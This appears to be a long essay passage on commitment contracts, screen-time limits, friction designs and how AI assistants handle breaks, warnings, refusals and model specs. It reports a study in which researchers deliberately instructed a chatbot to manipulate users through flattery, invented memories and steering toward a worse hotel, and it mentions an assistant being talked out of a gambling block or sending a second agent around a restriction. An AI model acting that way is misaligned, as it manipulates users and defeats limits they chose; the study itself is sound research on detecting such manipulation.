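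A user's sign-up can give an assistant permission to enforce a contract, but it is poor evidence that the contract will help the user. Suppose 60 per cent of a shopping agent's users accept an offer to charge them £20 whenever they buy something after midnight. To interpret this figure, the company could also offer some users a pointless contract, such as a charge for buying things before noon. If 30 per cent accept that one, many of the 60 per cent may be people who say yes to most things. To find out whether the charge helps, the company would have to make the offer to a random half of its users and later compare both halves on money spent, purchases regretted and charges paid. Telling users beforehand how many people in their position end up paying would probably reduce sign-ups, so a company that earns the £20 has a reason not to tell them.

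More recent work gives some grounds for optimism about milder contracts. *Put a Bet on It* (Spika, Wickström Östervall and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial with 1,629 gym-goers in Stockholm. Some were offered a contract with their own money at stake, and others a contract with nothing at stake. The paper reports that both kinds had the greatest effect on people who had been least active before, and that for them the effect outlasted the contract. A contract without a penalty can't cost users money, so it is safer to offer when nobody knows who will fail. None of the trials described here involved an AI coach. A coach that talks to users every day might make a contract without a penalty more effective, or might simply persuade more people to sign.

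### Subsidies, prizes and limits that users can undo

In a model by Carrera and colleagues, a subsidy for each gym visit, offered to everyone, benefited society far more than commitment contracts that raised attendance by the same amount. The contracts brought a modest gain because other people can use the forfeited money. A contract for 12 visits encourages people unevenly. A member who has been 11 times by the last day will lose $80 unless they go once more, while a member who has been 7 times with three days left may as well give up. A subsidy rewards every visit equally, and someone who falls ill loses only the reward for the visits they miss. The 2020 revision of the paper estimates that the best subsidy is $7.54 a visit.

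Someone has to fund a subsidy, much of the money goes to people who would have exercised anyway, and the effects may fade. In *Incentives, Commitments, and Habit Formation in Exercise*, Royer, Stehr and Sydnor studied workers at a large American company who were paid to use its gym. The payments strongly increased gym use, but on their own they had modest long-run effects at best. The change lasted longer in a group that could also take out a self-funded commitment contract. Contracts may therefore be more useful for keeping up a habit than for starting one, perhaps because people who have just spent a month going to the gym know better what they can manage.

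Prizes are another way to avoid taking users' money. *Physical activity after commitment lotteries* describes a trial in which overweight employees at six company gyms entered prize draws, but winners could claim the prize only if they had gone to the gym at least twice a week. Weekly draws for 13 weeks made no difference to attendance at the end of the year. Adding a larger draw after 26 weeks increased it, though attendance still fell once the draws ended. The employees' weight changed about as much with or without a lottery.

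Most companies won't pay their users to spend less or log off earlier, so for an AI assistant the realistic alternative to a stake is a limit that users can loosen after a wait. People want to bind themselves against temptation and also want room for needs they can't foresee. *Commitment Contracts* (Bond and Sigurdsson, 2018) shows that a single contract can provide both, but only if a person's needs vary over time in a particular way. A limit with a delay is a cruder solution that requires less foresight from the user. Someone who caps their spending at £50 a week and then needs £80 for a school uniform can wait a day and buy it. If they had staked £100 on the cap, buying the uniform would mean losing the £100.

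Users can also set such a limit too low or too high without a penalty, so partial awareness does less harm. But a limit that is easy to loosen may not restrain anyone. Evidence from the many people who set limits on their own screen time can help to show whether it does.

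## What phone-use tools show

Phones are good for testing whether people keep to limits they can loosen, because an app can record exactly what its user does. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. The participants installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app built for the experiment, which recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also use it to set a daily limit for any app, and any change to a limit took effect the next day. When the time ran out, Phone Dashboard closed the app. Some users could give themselves more time immediately, some had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and some couldn't extend the limit at all.

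Setting limits was optional and earned people nothing, but 89 per cent of those with access set limits tight enough to cut into their earlier use, and 78 per cent still had such limits more than three weeks after the last survey. Over 12 weeks, people with access used the six apps for 22 minutes a day less than the control group, a fall of 16 per cent. Limits that people could loosen did reduce their use, but by much less than they had planned. Without extensions, the limits they chose would have saved about 53 minutes a day across all their apps.

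The gym members who signed up to exercise less show why a sign-up may not prove that people want restraint. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept using limits for 12 weeks, whereas the gym members accepted an unfamiliar offer once. People who set tighter limits also tended to report more signs of addiction and a stronger wish to cut down. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks.

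About half of the time saved, 12 minutes a day, went to other apps on the same phone. That is a loss if people played games, but not if they listened to podcasts, which the average participant wanted to do slightly more. The surveys also helped people set limits that matched their own ideal screen time. Allcott and colleagues expect the feature would have had less effect without this help.

### From 22 minutes to 48

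*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief based on the experiment, uses a model to estimate that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of participants' use of the six apps, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than twice the 22 minutes that the limits saved, mainly because the model adds the effect of habit.

To measure habit, the economists offered another randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the apps for 56 minutes a day less while the payments lasted, 19 minutes less in the following three weeks, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

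In a simplified version of the model, using the apps for a minute less in one three-week period reduces use in the next by 19/56 = 0.34 of a minute. With each further period, that effect shrinks to 12/19 − 19/56 = 0.29 of its previous strength. If someone keeps their use down, the effects of all the earlier periods add up to 0.34 / (1 − 0.29) = 0.48 of a minute. Each minute cut directly therefore reduces use by another 0.48 of a minute through habit, which reduces it by 0.48 of that again, and so on, for a total of 1 / (1 − 0.48), or about 1.9 minutes. The limits cut use by about 24 minutes a day in their first six weeks, which gives a total reduction of about 24 × 1.9 = 46 minutes a day, close to the full model's 48.

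The estimate has weaknesses. The experiment took place in 2020, early in the pandemic and before short videos spread to most platforms. The participants were not typical of American adults, and the estimate rose when the economists reweighted the sample to look more like the country. They also assumed that the limits removed all temptation. If some remained, the true figure would be higher.

By the users' own standards, most of this extra use does little harm. The brief estimates the loss from self-control problems at roughly $4.62 per person over three weeks. At 48 minutes a day, the extra use totals nearly 17 hours in that time, so the loss is about 27 cents an hour. Many of those minutes must be nearly as good for users as what they would have done instead. The limits also did not significantly change overall well-being, although users reported fewer signs of addiction. For the average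 adult, these results support a reminder or an adjustable limit, but hardly a lockout imposed by someone else.

### Why one limit would not suit everyone

Individuals differ widely from the average. Self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 per cent of participants, but more than an hour for another 32 per cent. A rule that cut everyone's use by 48 minutes a day would take at least 38 minutes that people in the first group would want to keep when thinking calmly, and people in the second would still spend at least 12 minutes more than they wanted.

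A fixed limit is cruder still, because it is the same however much people want to use an app. In 2019 the American senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would have set a default limit of 30 minutes of social media a day. The average participant spent 153 minutes a day on the six apps, including 44 in web browsers. Even if all 48 unwanted minutes were spent on the other five apps, this person would still have wanted to use those for about an hour a day. Users could have changed Hawley's default, so it was closer to a nudge than to a ban, but it would have suited few of the people in this experiment.

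Allcott and colleagues conclude that broad, uniform rules probably suit this problem less well than tools that let people choose how much help they get. Their brief discusses several policies:

- Governments could require platforms and phone makers to build in better limits and regularly prompt users to consider setting them. They could also require default limits that users can adjust or turn off.
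- Designers could make users wait before they extend a limit. Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing mostly let people override a limit at once.
- Lawmakers could restrict particular features, for children or for everyone, and leave access alone.
- Platforms could share data with independent researchers, who could then measure what a design change does to people.

The brief expresses more doubt about banning young people from social media, because it is unclear whether no use is better for them than unregulated use. The experiment included only adults. Teenagers may also show little demand for self-set limits if they have not yet decided how much social media is good for them.

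A regulator that wants to restrict addictive features has to distinguish them from features that people simply enjoy. Allcott and colleagues suggest asking what users would choose in advance. By this test, an endless feed is addictive if people would rather not have it but scroll through it anyway, and merely good entertainment if they like it enough to set aside more time for it tomorrow. The test relies on people's considered preferences, which are hard to find out, but a company could at least ask its users and publish the answers.

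### Six seconds before Instagram

The app one sec intervenes when people open an app but doesn't limit their total time. Users pick the apps they open too often, most commonly Instagram. When they tap one of these, one sec shows a message and a breathing animation, which lasts six seconds by default. It then shows figures about their use and buttons to continue or go back.

Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, followed 280 users for six weeks. The users abandoned 36 per cent of their attempts to open an app, and by the end of the six weeks they were making 37 per cent fewer attempts than in the first week. Together these changes would reduce actual openings by about 60 per cent (1 − 0.64 × 0.63), close to the 57 per cent that Grüning and colleagues report.

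They also ran an online experiment with 500 people, using social media video clips, to find out which part of the app reduces viewing. The option to turn back reduced it most. The wait also reduced it, but the message asking people to reflect didn't.

The result matters morally because the most effective part of the app adds an option without removing any. A designer choosing between a longer wait and a clearer way to back out has a reason to try the second first, because an extra button hardly burdens people who go ahead, while a longer wait delays them all. Even Mill, who objected to taxes meant to deter drinkers, would have little reason to object to the button.

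The button makes leaving Instagram as easy as staying, at a moment when people would otherwise have carried on without deciding. It doesn't give them a new freedom, since they could always close Instagram, and the app has to interrupt them to offer it. ChatGPT's break message, by contrast, made continuing the easiest option.

### Users who stay and users who leave

Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024), in *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*, analysed records from 1,039 existing users of one sec, who had used it for 13.4 weeks on average. Attempts to open the chosen apps fell steeply at first, began to level off after about 20 days, and stayed low. The share of attempts that users abandoned also fell.

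Haliburton and colleagues think this second change shows that people were opening the apps more deliberately. One user said he used to tap on apps mindlessly but now usually had an objective. Another had grown so used to the wait that it no longer stopped him as it had at the start. Both probably happen, and we can't tell from the records whether someone made a considered decision or had just formed a habit of sitting through the animation.

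About 27 per cent of users took at least one break, meaning more than two days without a recorded attempt. Breaks most often started on a Friday and ended on a Sunday. Attempts rose sharply just before a break and were high again on the user's return, then dropped within hours. Haliburton and colleagues infer that the effect doesn't outlast the friction. The evidence is indirect because one sec recorded nothing during the breaks, so someone who ignored Instagram all weekend would look the same as someone who had switched one sec off. Several users said they turned it off for holidays or free time. There is nothing wrong with doing so, and users who turn it back on are renewing their commitment.

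Both papers study people who chose the app because they wanted to cut down, and the second also leaves out anyone who had already deleted it in irritation. Both compare people's later use with their first days on one sec, not with similar people who didn't use it. Some of them might have cut down anyway, as with self-excluded gamblers. Both papers also have a conflict of interest, since Frederik Riedel, whose company makes the app, co-wrote them and one sec's research page lists Grüning as its lead scientist.

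A trial with a control group would answer some of these doubts. *Mindless Entry or Timeless Engagement?* (Grüning and Popova, 2025) describes a registered plan for one with 1,600 new users of the app. The trial would compare no intervention with a wait before opening an app, a wait after a set time inside it, and both waits together.

### The Danish experiment

The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) describes the regulator's experiment with the app one sec. The Authority recruited 269 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and recorded their use for two weeks without any friction. It then randomly assigned each teenager one of three versions for four weeks. One imposed a six-second wait at every opening. Another required them to enter how long they meant to stay, and reminded them if they stayed longer. The third asked about their reasons and feelings, but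 only at every fifth opening, and made little difference, possibly because it appeared so rarely.

| Change from the first two weeks | Planning | Six-second wait |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time on social media | −31% | −36% |
| Number of sessions | −38% | −59% |
| Average length of a session | +27% | +40% |
| Daily time, heavy users | −37% | −42% |

The wait reduced the number of sessions far more than the time spent, because the remaining sessions were longer. One sec's website advertises a 57 per cent cut in "app usage", but that figure measures how often people opened apps, so the fall in time spent was probably smaller.

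The teenagers were as satisfied with social media as before, although someone who had used it three hours a day would have given up about an hour. This suggests the lost time meant little to them. But they didn't report greater well-being or a stronger sense of control. The clearest practical gains were that social media use during school hours fell by about 40 per cent and uninterrupted time at night rose by nearly 16 minutes.

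Planning worked better for the teenagers who seemed to need it most, reducing use by 36 per cent among those with low self-control and by 25 per cent among those with high self-control. The effect of the wait differed less between the two groups. The wait also delays people who still open the app. The median participant opened Snapchat 25 times a day before the friction began, so waiting six seconds each time would add up to two and a half minutes a day. One adult in the study by Haliburton and colleagues left Snapchat off his list because he often wanted to take a picture quickly.

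### Stronger restrictions and what they lose

*GoalKeeper* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2019) compared a warning with two kinds of lockout. Over four weeks, 36 people tried three versions of an app that let them set a daily limit on their phone use. After they reached the limit, the first version only showed repeated reminders. The second, a weak lockout, blocked the phone for 1 minute, then for 5, 15, 30 and 60 minutes, with some time to use it in between. The third, a strong lockout, blocked it until midnight.

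The strong lockout reduced phone use most, and the reminders reduced it least because people often ignored them. But participants liked the weak lockout best and the strong lockout least. They apparently wanted more than information, as long as they could use their phones again before the day was over. Both lockouts caused more frustration and pressure than the reminders, mainly because people use phones for so many purposes. For example, someone who has used up the day's allowance on videos may still need a map in the evening.

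Making apps harder to open also discourages people from using them. In a trial with 40 people, *LocknType* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2019) found that a pause with a button to press discouraged 13.1 per cent of app use, while having to type 30 digits discouraged 47.5 per cent. More than half the time, people typed all 30 digits and used the app anyway.

A strict tool also stops helping users who get irritated and delete it. Suppose a lockout saves each user an hour a day, but three-quarters of them delete it after two weeks. Over 12 weeks, it would save an average of 22.5 minutes a day per person who installed it, about as much as the adjustable limits in Phone Dashboard. Only about 4 per cent of the people with those limits permanently opted out, although they were taking part in a paid study.

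Users who drop a stricter setting may never return to it, even when they are optimistic that they will. Haliburton and colleagues cite this finding from an analysis by Kovacs and colleagues of logs from more than 8,000 users of HabitLab, a platform that helps people spend less time online. People are similarly overconfident that they will send in rebate forms. A designer who wants to keep users who find a setting too strict should offer them a milder one when they are about to quit, since most will otherwise have no restraint at all.

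Limits can be too generous as well as too strict. The newsletter article *Are screen time limits backfiring?* describes a series of experiments in which people who set a time limit spent longer on a task than people without one, unless the limit was very low. In the last experiment, people who had to choose a limit of 10 to 40 seconds for browsing spent less time than people with no limit. People may treat a comfortable limit as an allowance they are free to use up. Limits don't always backfire, since Phone Dashboard's limits reduced use for 12 weeks on people's own phones. But its users had help choosing limits below their usual use, and a tool that simply suggests two hours a day could do more harm than good.

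### Messages written for one user

A language model could use what it knows about someone's day to write a new message each time they open an app, and to choose when to show it. Results from simpler tools suggest that better wording alone won't achieve much. In the online experiment, the fixed message in the app one sec had no effect, while the plain button beside it worked well.

The subject of a message may matter more than its style. Haliburton and colleagues describe MindPhone, a tool that asked people, when they unlocked their phones, either why they were opening them or what they planned to do afterwards. The second question significantly reduced their phone use. A language model with access to a calendar could make that question more specific by mentioning, for instance, a train at eight. Several people using one sec had trouble with apps that mix messages they need with feeds they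 want to avoid. A language model could also recognise when a user is opening Instagram to answer a friend, and not interrupt.

Automatic timing would also help people who never adjust their settings. Haliburton and colleagues found that nine in ten of the users they studied had used the six-second default, and some found the other options overwhelming. In a trial they cite, 20 people used a tool that detected their phone habits and suggested alternatives. These people spent less time on the apps they had chosen and on their phones overall. But Haliburton and colleagues warn that people may distrust settings that change by themselves, or feel they have given up control.

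Wellspent, an app without a language model, shows a full-screen reminder once users pass a limit they have set. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* reports a trial in which the app reduced time on people's most problematic apps but didn't significantly improve their confidence in managing by themselves. If a model decided when to step in, instead of users setting the limit, they would get even less practice at managing their own use.

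People who know themselves better seem to benefit more from phone-use tools. *Boosting digital agency through a self-nudge app*, a dissertation on one sec, reports a study of 1,809 users in which more self-aware people were more likely to change their behaviour and keep using the app. A language model might help the others by pointing out patterns they have missed, such as watching an hour of videos every night after saying they were going to bed. It would have to identify those patterns correctly, because people who know themselves less well are also less able to correct its mistakes.

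A developer could test whether generated messages help by randomly varying only the words and keeping the wait and the buttons the same. The number of people who decide not to open the app would be a poor measure of success on its own, because a model trained to raise that number might learn to exaggerate the harm of ten minutes on Instagram or to shame people for wanting to use it.

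## Warnings, breaks and refusals in AI assistants

An AI assistant that suggests a break interrupts its own use, whereas a phone-use tool usually interrupts the use of another company's app. The company that decides when the assistant suggests a break, and how firmly to word it, also gains or loses money when the user stays.

### From a suggested break to a closed chat

OpenAI added break prompts to ChatGPT in August 2025. They appear during long sessions, and users can dismiss them at once. There seems to be no published trial of break prompts in any assistant, so we don't know whether they shorten conversations or whether people who stop are glad they did. Evidence from phones suggests the effect may be small. People often ignored GoalKeeper's reminders, and in the experiment on one sec, the button to turn back worked but the message asking people to reflect did not. In ChatGPT's prompt,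 the large button is the one that continues the chat. A company could easily test break prompts by showing them to a random half of the users whose sessions reach an hour, then asking both groups the next day whether they had stayed too long.

Some assistants also remind users that they are talking to a machine, and some laws now require this. A reminder is useful to someone who has started to believe otherwise, but it does little for a user who already knows. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that these reminders can hurt isolated users. Someone whose only conversation of the day is with a chatbot learns nothing new from the reminder and has to read again that nobody is there. This is an argument about a risk, not evidence of how many people are harmed. It counts mainly against reminders sent on a fixed schedule, and a chatbot should still answer truthfully when a user asks what it is.

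When a user writes about suicide, an assistant usually gives a helpline number. This referral adds an option without restricting the user, as long as the conversation can continue. Some assistants can also end a conversation, typically one that has become abusive. This is a weak lockout because the user can normally open another chat straight away. But for someone in distress, it could be worse than a long lockout from a game because it takes away company when they are asking for it.

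Refusals are harder to judge because they can serve different people. OpenAI's goals for an earlier version of its model rules included preventing serious harm to users and others, and protecting the company from legal and reputational harm (OpenAI, 2025). An assistant that won't discuss a user's medication may be protecting the user from an overdose or its maker from a lawsuit, and a user told only "I can't help with that" can't tell which. If the assistant gives the real reason, the user can decide whether to ask a pharmacist instead.

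### Why an assistant is not a timer

Many people follow an AI assistant's advice. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2026) cites a trial with 6,474 people in which up to 79 per cent followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after one twenty-minute conversation. More than 60 per cent did so even when the recommendations were high-stakes. A suggestion such as "You might want to sleep on it" may therefore influence a user more when it comes from an assistant than when it appears in a box on a shopping site. Greater influence makes an intervention more effective if the assistant is right about the user and more harmful if it is wrong.

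An assistant can also use what it remembers about its user. According to research cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, both such personal information and further training can make a chatbot more persuasive, though the training sometimes makes it less factually accurate. A model trained to persuade more people to take breaks could become less accurate too.

Timing is a more promising advantage. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study in which people disregarded warnings much less often when they weren't busy with something else. An assistant could wait until it has answered the question, whereas a timer can ring in the middle of a sentence. An assistant could also reword the warning each time, since repeated warnings lose their effect and varying their appearance slows the decline. Rewording helps if the warning is worth reading, but an assistant that keeps rewording unwanted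 advice is nagging, and people also learn to ignore messages because they are no use to them.

Finally, users can argue with an assistant. If it suggests going to bed, "I'm off work tomorrow" is a good answer, and one that a timer can't take into account. But a gambler who wants a block lifted may be good at inventing reasons, and if the model can be talked into lifting the block, it will fail when the gambler most needs it. A waiting period that the gambler chose in advance should therefore run in ordinary software that the assistant can't change. The assistant can still explain the wait and sympathise.

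### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave. At the end of October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, so they need judgement for situations that their instructions don't cover.

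Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises what the values mean. A model supports human agency by leaving people better able to work things out, decide and act on their own. It shows care by considering the situation of everyone its work affects, following social and professional norms, and producing trustworthy work. It minimises harm by respecting firm safety limits and considering the likely consequences of its actions.

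Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that these values often conflict. In the case of the companion at 2 a.m., faithfulness seems to favour continuing because the user is still asking questions, while harm minimisation and care favour mentioning the time. Agency could support either, since a reminder helps users choose but an assistant that decides their bedtime does not.

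OpenAI's Spec says, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that a model that follows instructions only literally, or aims at immediate approval, will fail people in cases they did not foresee. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgement for theirs and risks paternalism. The Spec says the model should instead consider how the user might respond to relevant information, to consequences they have overlooked, or to a chance to think. For example, if a user might later regret sending an angry email, the model may raise the point and help them reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

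Under this approach, the user's considered preference gives the model a reason to speak up, but the model follows what the user chooses in the moment. Mowshowitz says more bluntly that the AI should warn people that they are being idiots and then let them be idiots. Mill drew nearly the same line between pleading with people and compelling them.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published before the reorganisation, gives a reason for this restraint. If OpenAI trained its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This effectively concedes that a developer lacks the standing to overrule its users for their own good. The concession only partly answers the worry about domination, because OpenAI still writes the Spec, trains the models to follow it, and can change it.

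The Spec also determines who can change an intervention. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. A user can probably stop reminders about sleep by asking. But if a shop builds its shopping agent on OpenAI's model, the shop decides whether to delay late-night orders, and customers can change only the settings it lets them change.

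Under these rules, a wish that the assistant remembers has little effect on later requests. Mowshowitz describes several new pages on context, which allow the model to adjust to what it knows about a user but not to overgeneralise from it or override the details of a request. Suppose a user says in March that they want to gamble less, then asks in June for the odds on a match. On a natural reading, the assistant may mention the earlier remark but should then give the odds. A user who wants the assistant to refuse in June has to ask for that in March. Another new note says that the model shouldn't get round a restriction by delegating the task, so an assistant that has agreed to keep its user off betting sites can't send a second agent to open one.

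OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, so the document is better evidence of the company's aims than of how its models currently behave. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The angry email example has the same weakness, since nearly everyone would accept being asked once before it goes out. The harder case is a user who has regretted sending three such emails this month and says "just send it" about the fourth.

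### Rules, character and reliance

Anthropic's counterpart to the Spec is a constitution for its assistant, Claude. Mowshowitz says the Spec consists of principles and rules of action, while the constitution emphasises character and virtue. He thinks the October revision increased this difference, because OpenAI dropped passages about kindness and loving humanity.

The two approaches would differ most clearly when a user has told the assistant not to express concern about them. Suppose this user is working through a third night without sleep and asks for help with a spreadsheet. A model that follows rules should help without mentioning sleep, unless some rule makes an exception for danger. A model trained to have a good character might mention it anyway, as a friend might. The user may need to hear this, but they asked not to, and they can't easily predict when the assistant will override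 their request. Rules are easier to check and to complain about than a model's judgement.

Mowshowitz regrets the loss of kindness, which he thinks OpenAI wrongly treated as a matter of style. But the narrower idea of care may be safer for interventions in people's habits. It is closer to what we expect of a good solicitor than of a friend, and it would not require an assistant to pretend to be sad that a user is still awake.

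Reliance on an AI assistant develops more slowly than the harm from a single late night, and is harder to address with a break prompt. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude to find how often the assistant undermines people's own judgement about their beliefs, values or actions. It reports that the potential for this appears to be increasing. In July 2026, Anthropic also introduced a feature for users to reflect on how they use Claude. Such a tool suits the problem better than an interruption, because someone who has handed over their decisions one at a time may not see anything wrong with the latest one.

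### The dog that barks at chatbots

The best evidence on warnings in conversations with AI comes from Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment with AI Watchdog, an animated dog that sits beside a chat window. A separate language model reads each exchange. When it detects a dark pattern in the chatbot's reply, the dog barks and names the suspected type of pattern.

The 150 participants planned a week in Paris and then researched a presentation on social media, both with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to manipulate them at ten fixed points, each followed by a choice participants had to make. At one point the chatbot praised one hotel warmly and described the other in a single flat sentence, although the first was more expensive and had worse Google reviews. At other points it flattered people, claimed to have memories of its own, slipped in topics they hadn't raised, or encouraged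 something unwise.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of five groups:

| Group | What participants met | Share of steered choices that followed the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Only the chatbot | 71.7% |
| Plain warning | A message at each detection, which they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning and written reply | The same, but they had to write an answer before going on | 63.0% |
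| Briefing | An explanation of the five patterns before they began | No significant reduction |
| Briefing and exercise | The same, and they drafted a manipulative message themselves | No significant reduction |

People without help followed the chatbot in about seven out of ten steered choices, and people with a plain warning did so in a little over five. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had predicted that the warning with a written reply would protect people best. People in that group followed the chatbot 63 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate with no intervention or with the plain warning. So there is no good evidence that adding the reply helped or did harm. The groups averaged only 30 people, and the true difference could lie in either direction.

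Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80 per cent never flagged a manipulative one. The plain warning changed what people chose without making them report more manipulation. Flattery was flagged least often, 4 per cent of the time, and was the most effective pattern, with 77 per cent going along with it. People flagged the chatbot's claims to human memories more often, 14 per cent of the time, but still followed 73.3 per cent of the suggestions that came with them. Most took the advice that came with its absurd claim to have smelled the bread in Paris, for example. This gives some reason to doubt how much it will help to remind people that the chatbot is a machine.

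However, following the chatbot wasn't always a mistake. One of the "harmful" suggestions in the Paris task was to enjoy rich food because the user was on holiday, and many sensible people would calmly agree to that weeks in advance. A drop in compliance therefore includes refusals of harmless pleasures as well as bad choices avoided. The hotel choice is the fairer test, since few people want to pay more for a hotel with worse reviews. Two tasks in one sitting also can't show whether people still heed the dog after a month.

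Earlier research on making people think before they accept an AI's answer has had mixed results. In the review by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people relied less on bad recommendations when they had to commit to their own judgement before seeing the AI's. But three such measures failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatry. Asking for a judgement beforehand also differs from asking for a written reply afterwards, when people have already seen the recommendation and must fill in a box before they can get back to planning their trip.

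Another advantage of the dog over a warning built into the assistant is that someone other than the chatbot provider can own it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues kept it separate so that it would not share the provider's incentives, and chose a model that others could eventually run on a user's own device. A provider may well warn users about their habits, but it has less reason to build something that warns them about its own product.

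### Six ways to slow a chatbot down

Other researchers put friction into the chat itself to keep people from handing over all their thinking. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, collected 73 designs from 24 earlier papers and built six of their own. Twenty-four people then used them for short writing tasks:

| Design | What the user meets |
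|---|---|
| Think Multiplier | A request must have at least 20 words, and the reply is at most about half as long |
| User Echo | Users draft their own answer before the chatbot gives its answer |
| Hold Reveal | The reply stays blurred unless users hold down four keys at the corners of the keyboard |
| Timer Lockout | Users slide a control to see the reply for 15 seconds, and can't copy it |
| Less is More | The chatbot writes one sentence at a time |
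| Elenchus | The chatbot only asks questions |

All six designs increased the workload and took longer than an ordinary chatbot, and they made people feel that the text was more their own. Their effects on what people remembered were less consistent. The increase in ownership is weak evidence that a design is good, because people tend to feel that something is theirs when they have worked for it, and pointless work could have the same effect. Holding down four keys with both hands has nothing to do with the quality of an essay, and would exclude anyone who can use only one hand.

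Chen and Gero draw a better distinction between effort that goes into the task and effort that goes into managing the interface. Drafting an answer first is work that a writer might have wanted to do anyway. They discarded several designs that only obstructed the writer, including one that made the text shake and one that replaced some of the nouns with symbols. They also decided against long waits for a reply, arguing that these may suit a tool meant to get people off an app but risk feeling like a punishment in a quick back-and-forth.

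People also react differently to such obstacles. In *Drag or Traction*, Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026) watched six designers use a tool that hid every second word of its ideas, released them slowly, or expressed them as cryptic metaphors. Some enjoyed the friction, including one who thought of her own ideas during the delay before returning to the tool's, and another who treated the metaphors as a game. Two others resisted it. One of them said "It's just annoying", and had pasted the tool's text word for word when there was no friction.

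Kocaballi and colleagues conclude that the people who most need friction are the least likely to accept it. Their evidence only suggests this, because it comes from six designers who all met the obstacles in the same order. Calling it a need also assumes that the designer who pasted the text was making a mistake. She wanted ideas quickly so that she could move on, and she got them. If she would say the same when she wasn't in a hurry, the friction serves the researchers' view of good design rather than hers. The researchers do recommend that users always be able to turn the friction off.

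### Earning the full chatbot

An obstacle that disappears once people have done some thinking might be fairer than one that stays for a fixed time. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tested such an obstacle at Google DeepMind. Participants wrote an essay of at least 200 words on the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources. In the Engage-to-Unlock version, they began with a chatbot that guided them like a tutor. The ordinary chatbot, which would write text for them, became available once their draft contained a position and at least one argument for it. An on-screen circle showed their progress.

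The study separates the effect of thinking from the effect of waiting. One group had no AI, one had the ordinary chatbot from the start, and one began with the tutor and had to unlock the ordinary chatbot. A fourth group also began with the tutor, but each member got the ordinary chatbot after the same time as someone in the unlocking group, regardless of what they had written. If delay were all that mattered, the last two groups should have behaved alike.

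Afterwards, everyone judged without help eight short AI-written passages about the same sources. Half contained a planted error, either a misreported finding or a conclusion that the evidence didn't support. 398 people completed the study and passed its attention checks.

The unlocking group spent longer on the essay and reported more effort than people who had the ordinary chatbot from the start, but then judged the passages faster. Total time did not differ significantly between the groups. The unlocking group had the highest accuracy relative to time taken of all four groups. They also sent more prompts than either of the other groups with AI, so the obstacle had not discouraged them from using the chatbot. They judged the passages faster than the group that had only waited and were better at identifying the type of error, but were about equally good at detecting errors.

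These results tentatively favour friction that responds to the user. The main gain was speed, and nobody yet knows whether it lasts beyond one session. Su and colleagues also recruited the waiting group later and separately rather than randomly assigning people to wait or unlock, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The comparison with the ordinary chatbot is sounder because they assigned those participants at random.

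A study by Zhi and colleagues, cited by Su and colleagues, found that early access to a language model helped people think critically when they were short of time but could harm their thinking when they had plenty. An assistant that makes students draft first could therefore help a student who has weeks left but hinder one whose essay is due in an hour.

The unlocking design would be a poor fit for purchases if copied unchanged. The software checked only that the essay had a position and a reason, which anyone writing an argument needs. A shopping agent that released an order only after the user typed an adequate reason would make people justify spending their own money. It would also block purchases by people who don't write easily. One feature is still worth copying. The essay software removed the obstacle as soon as it had served its purpose, so nobody had to wait unnecessarily.

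### A cap that saves computing power

Many assistants stop people after a certain amount of use. *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (The AI Downside, 2026), a blog post that collects users' complaints, reports that by September 2026 OpenAI had brought back five-hour usage limits, along with "usage multipliers" that differ between models. Subscribers complained that just keeping track of what they were paying for took real effort.

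A usage cap that exists to save computing power measures computing, so a limit meant to protect the user's wellbeing would need a different measure, even though the two look very similar to someone who is cut off after chatting all evening. Suppose a plan allows 100 units every five hours, a large programming task takes 10 units, and a short chat message takes 0.2. A programmer who runs ten tasks before lunch uses up the allowance. A lonely user who sends a message every minute uses 12 units an hour, or 60 in five hours, and never reaches the cap. If that user switches to a model that uses three times as many units, the same conversation takes 36 units an hour and stops after about two hours and 47 minutes, although the user is no more lonely or short of sleep than before.

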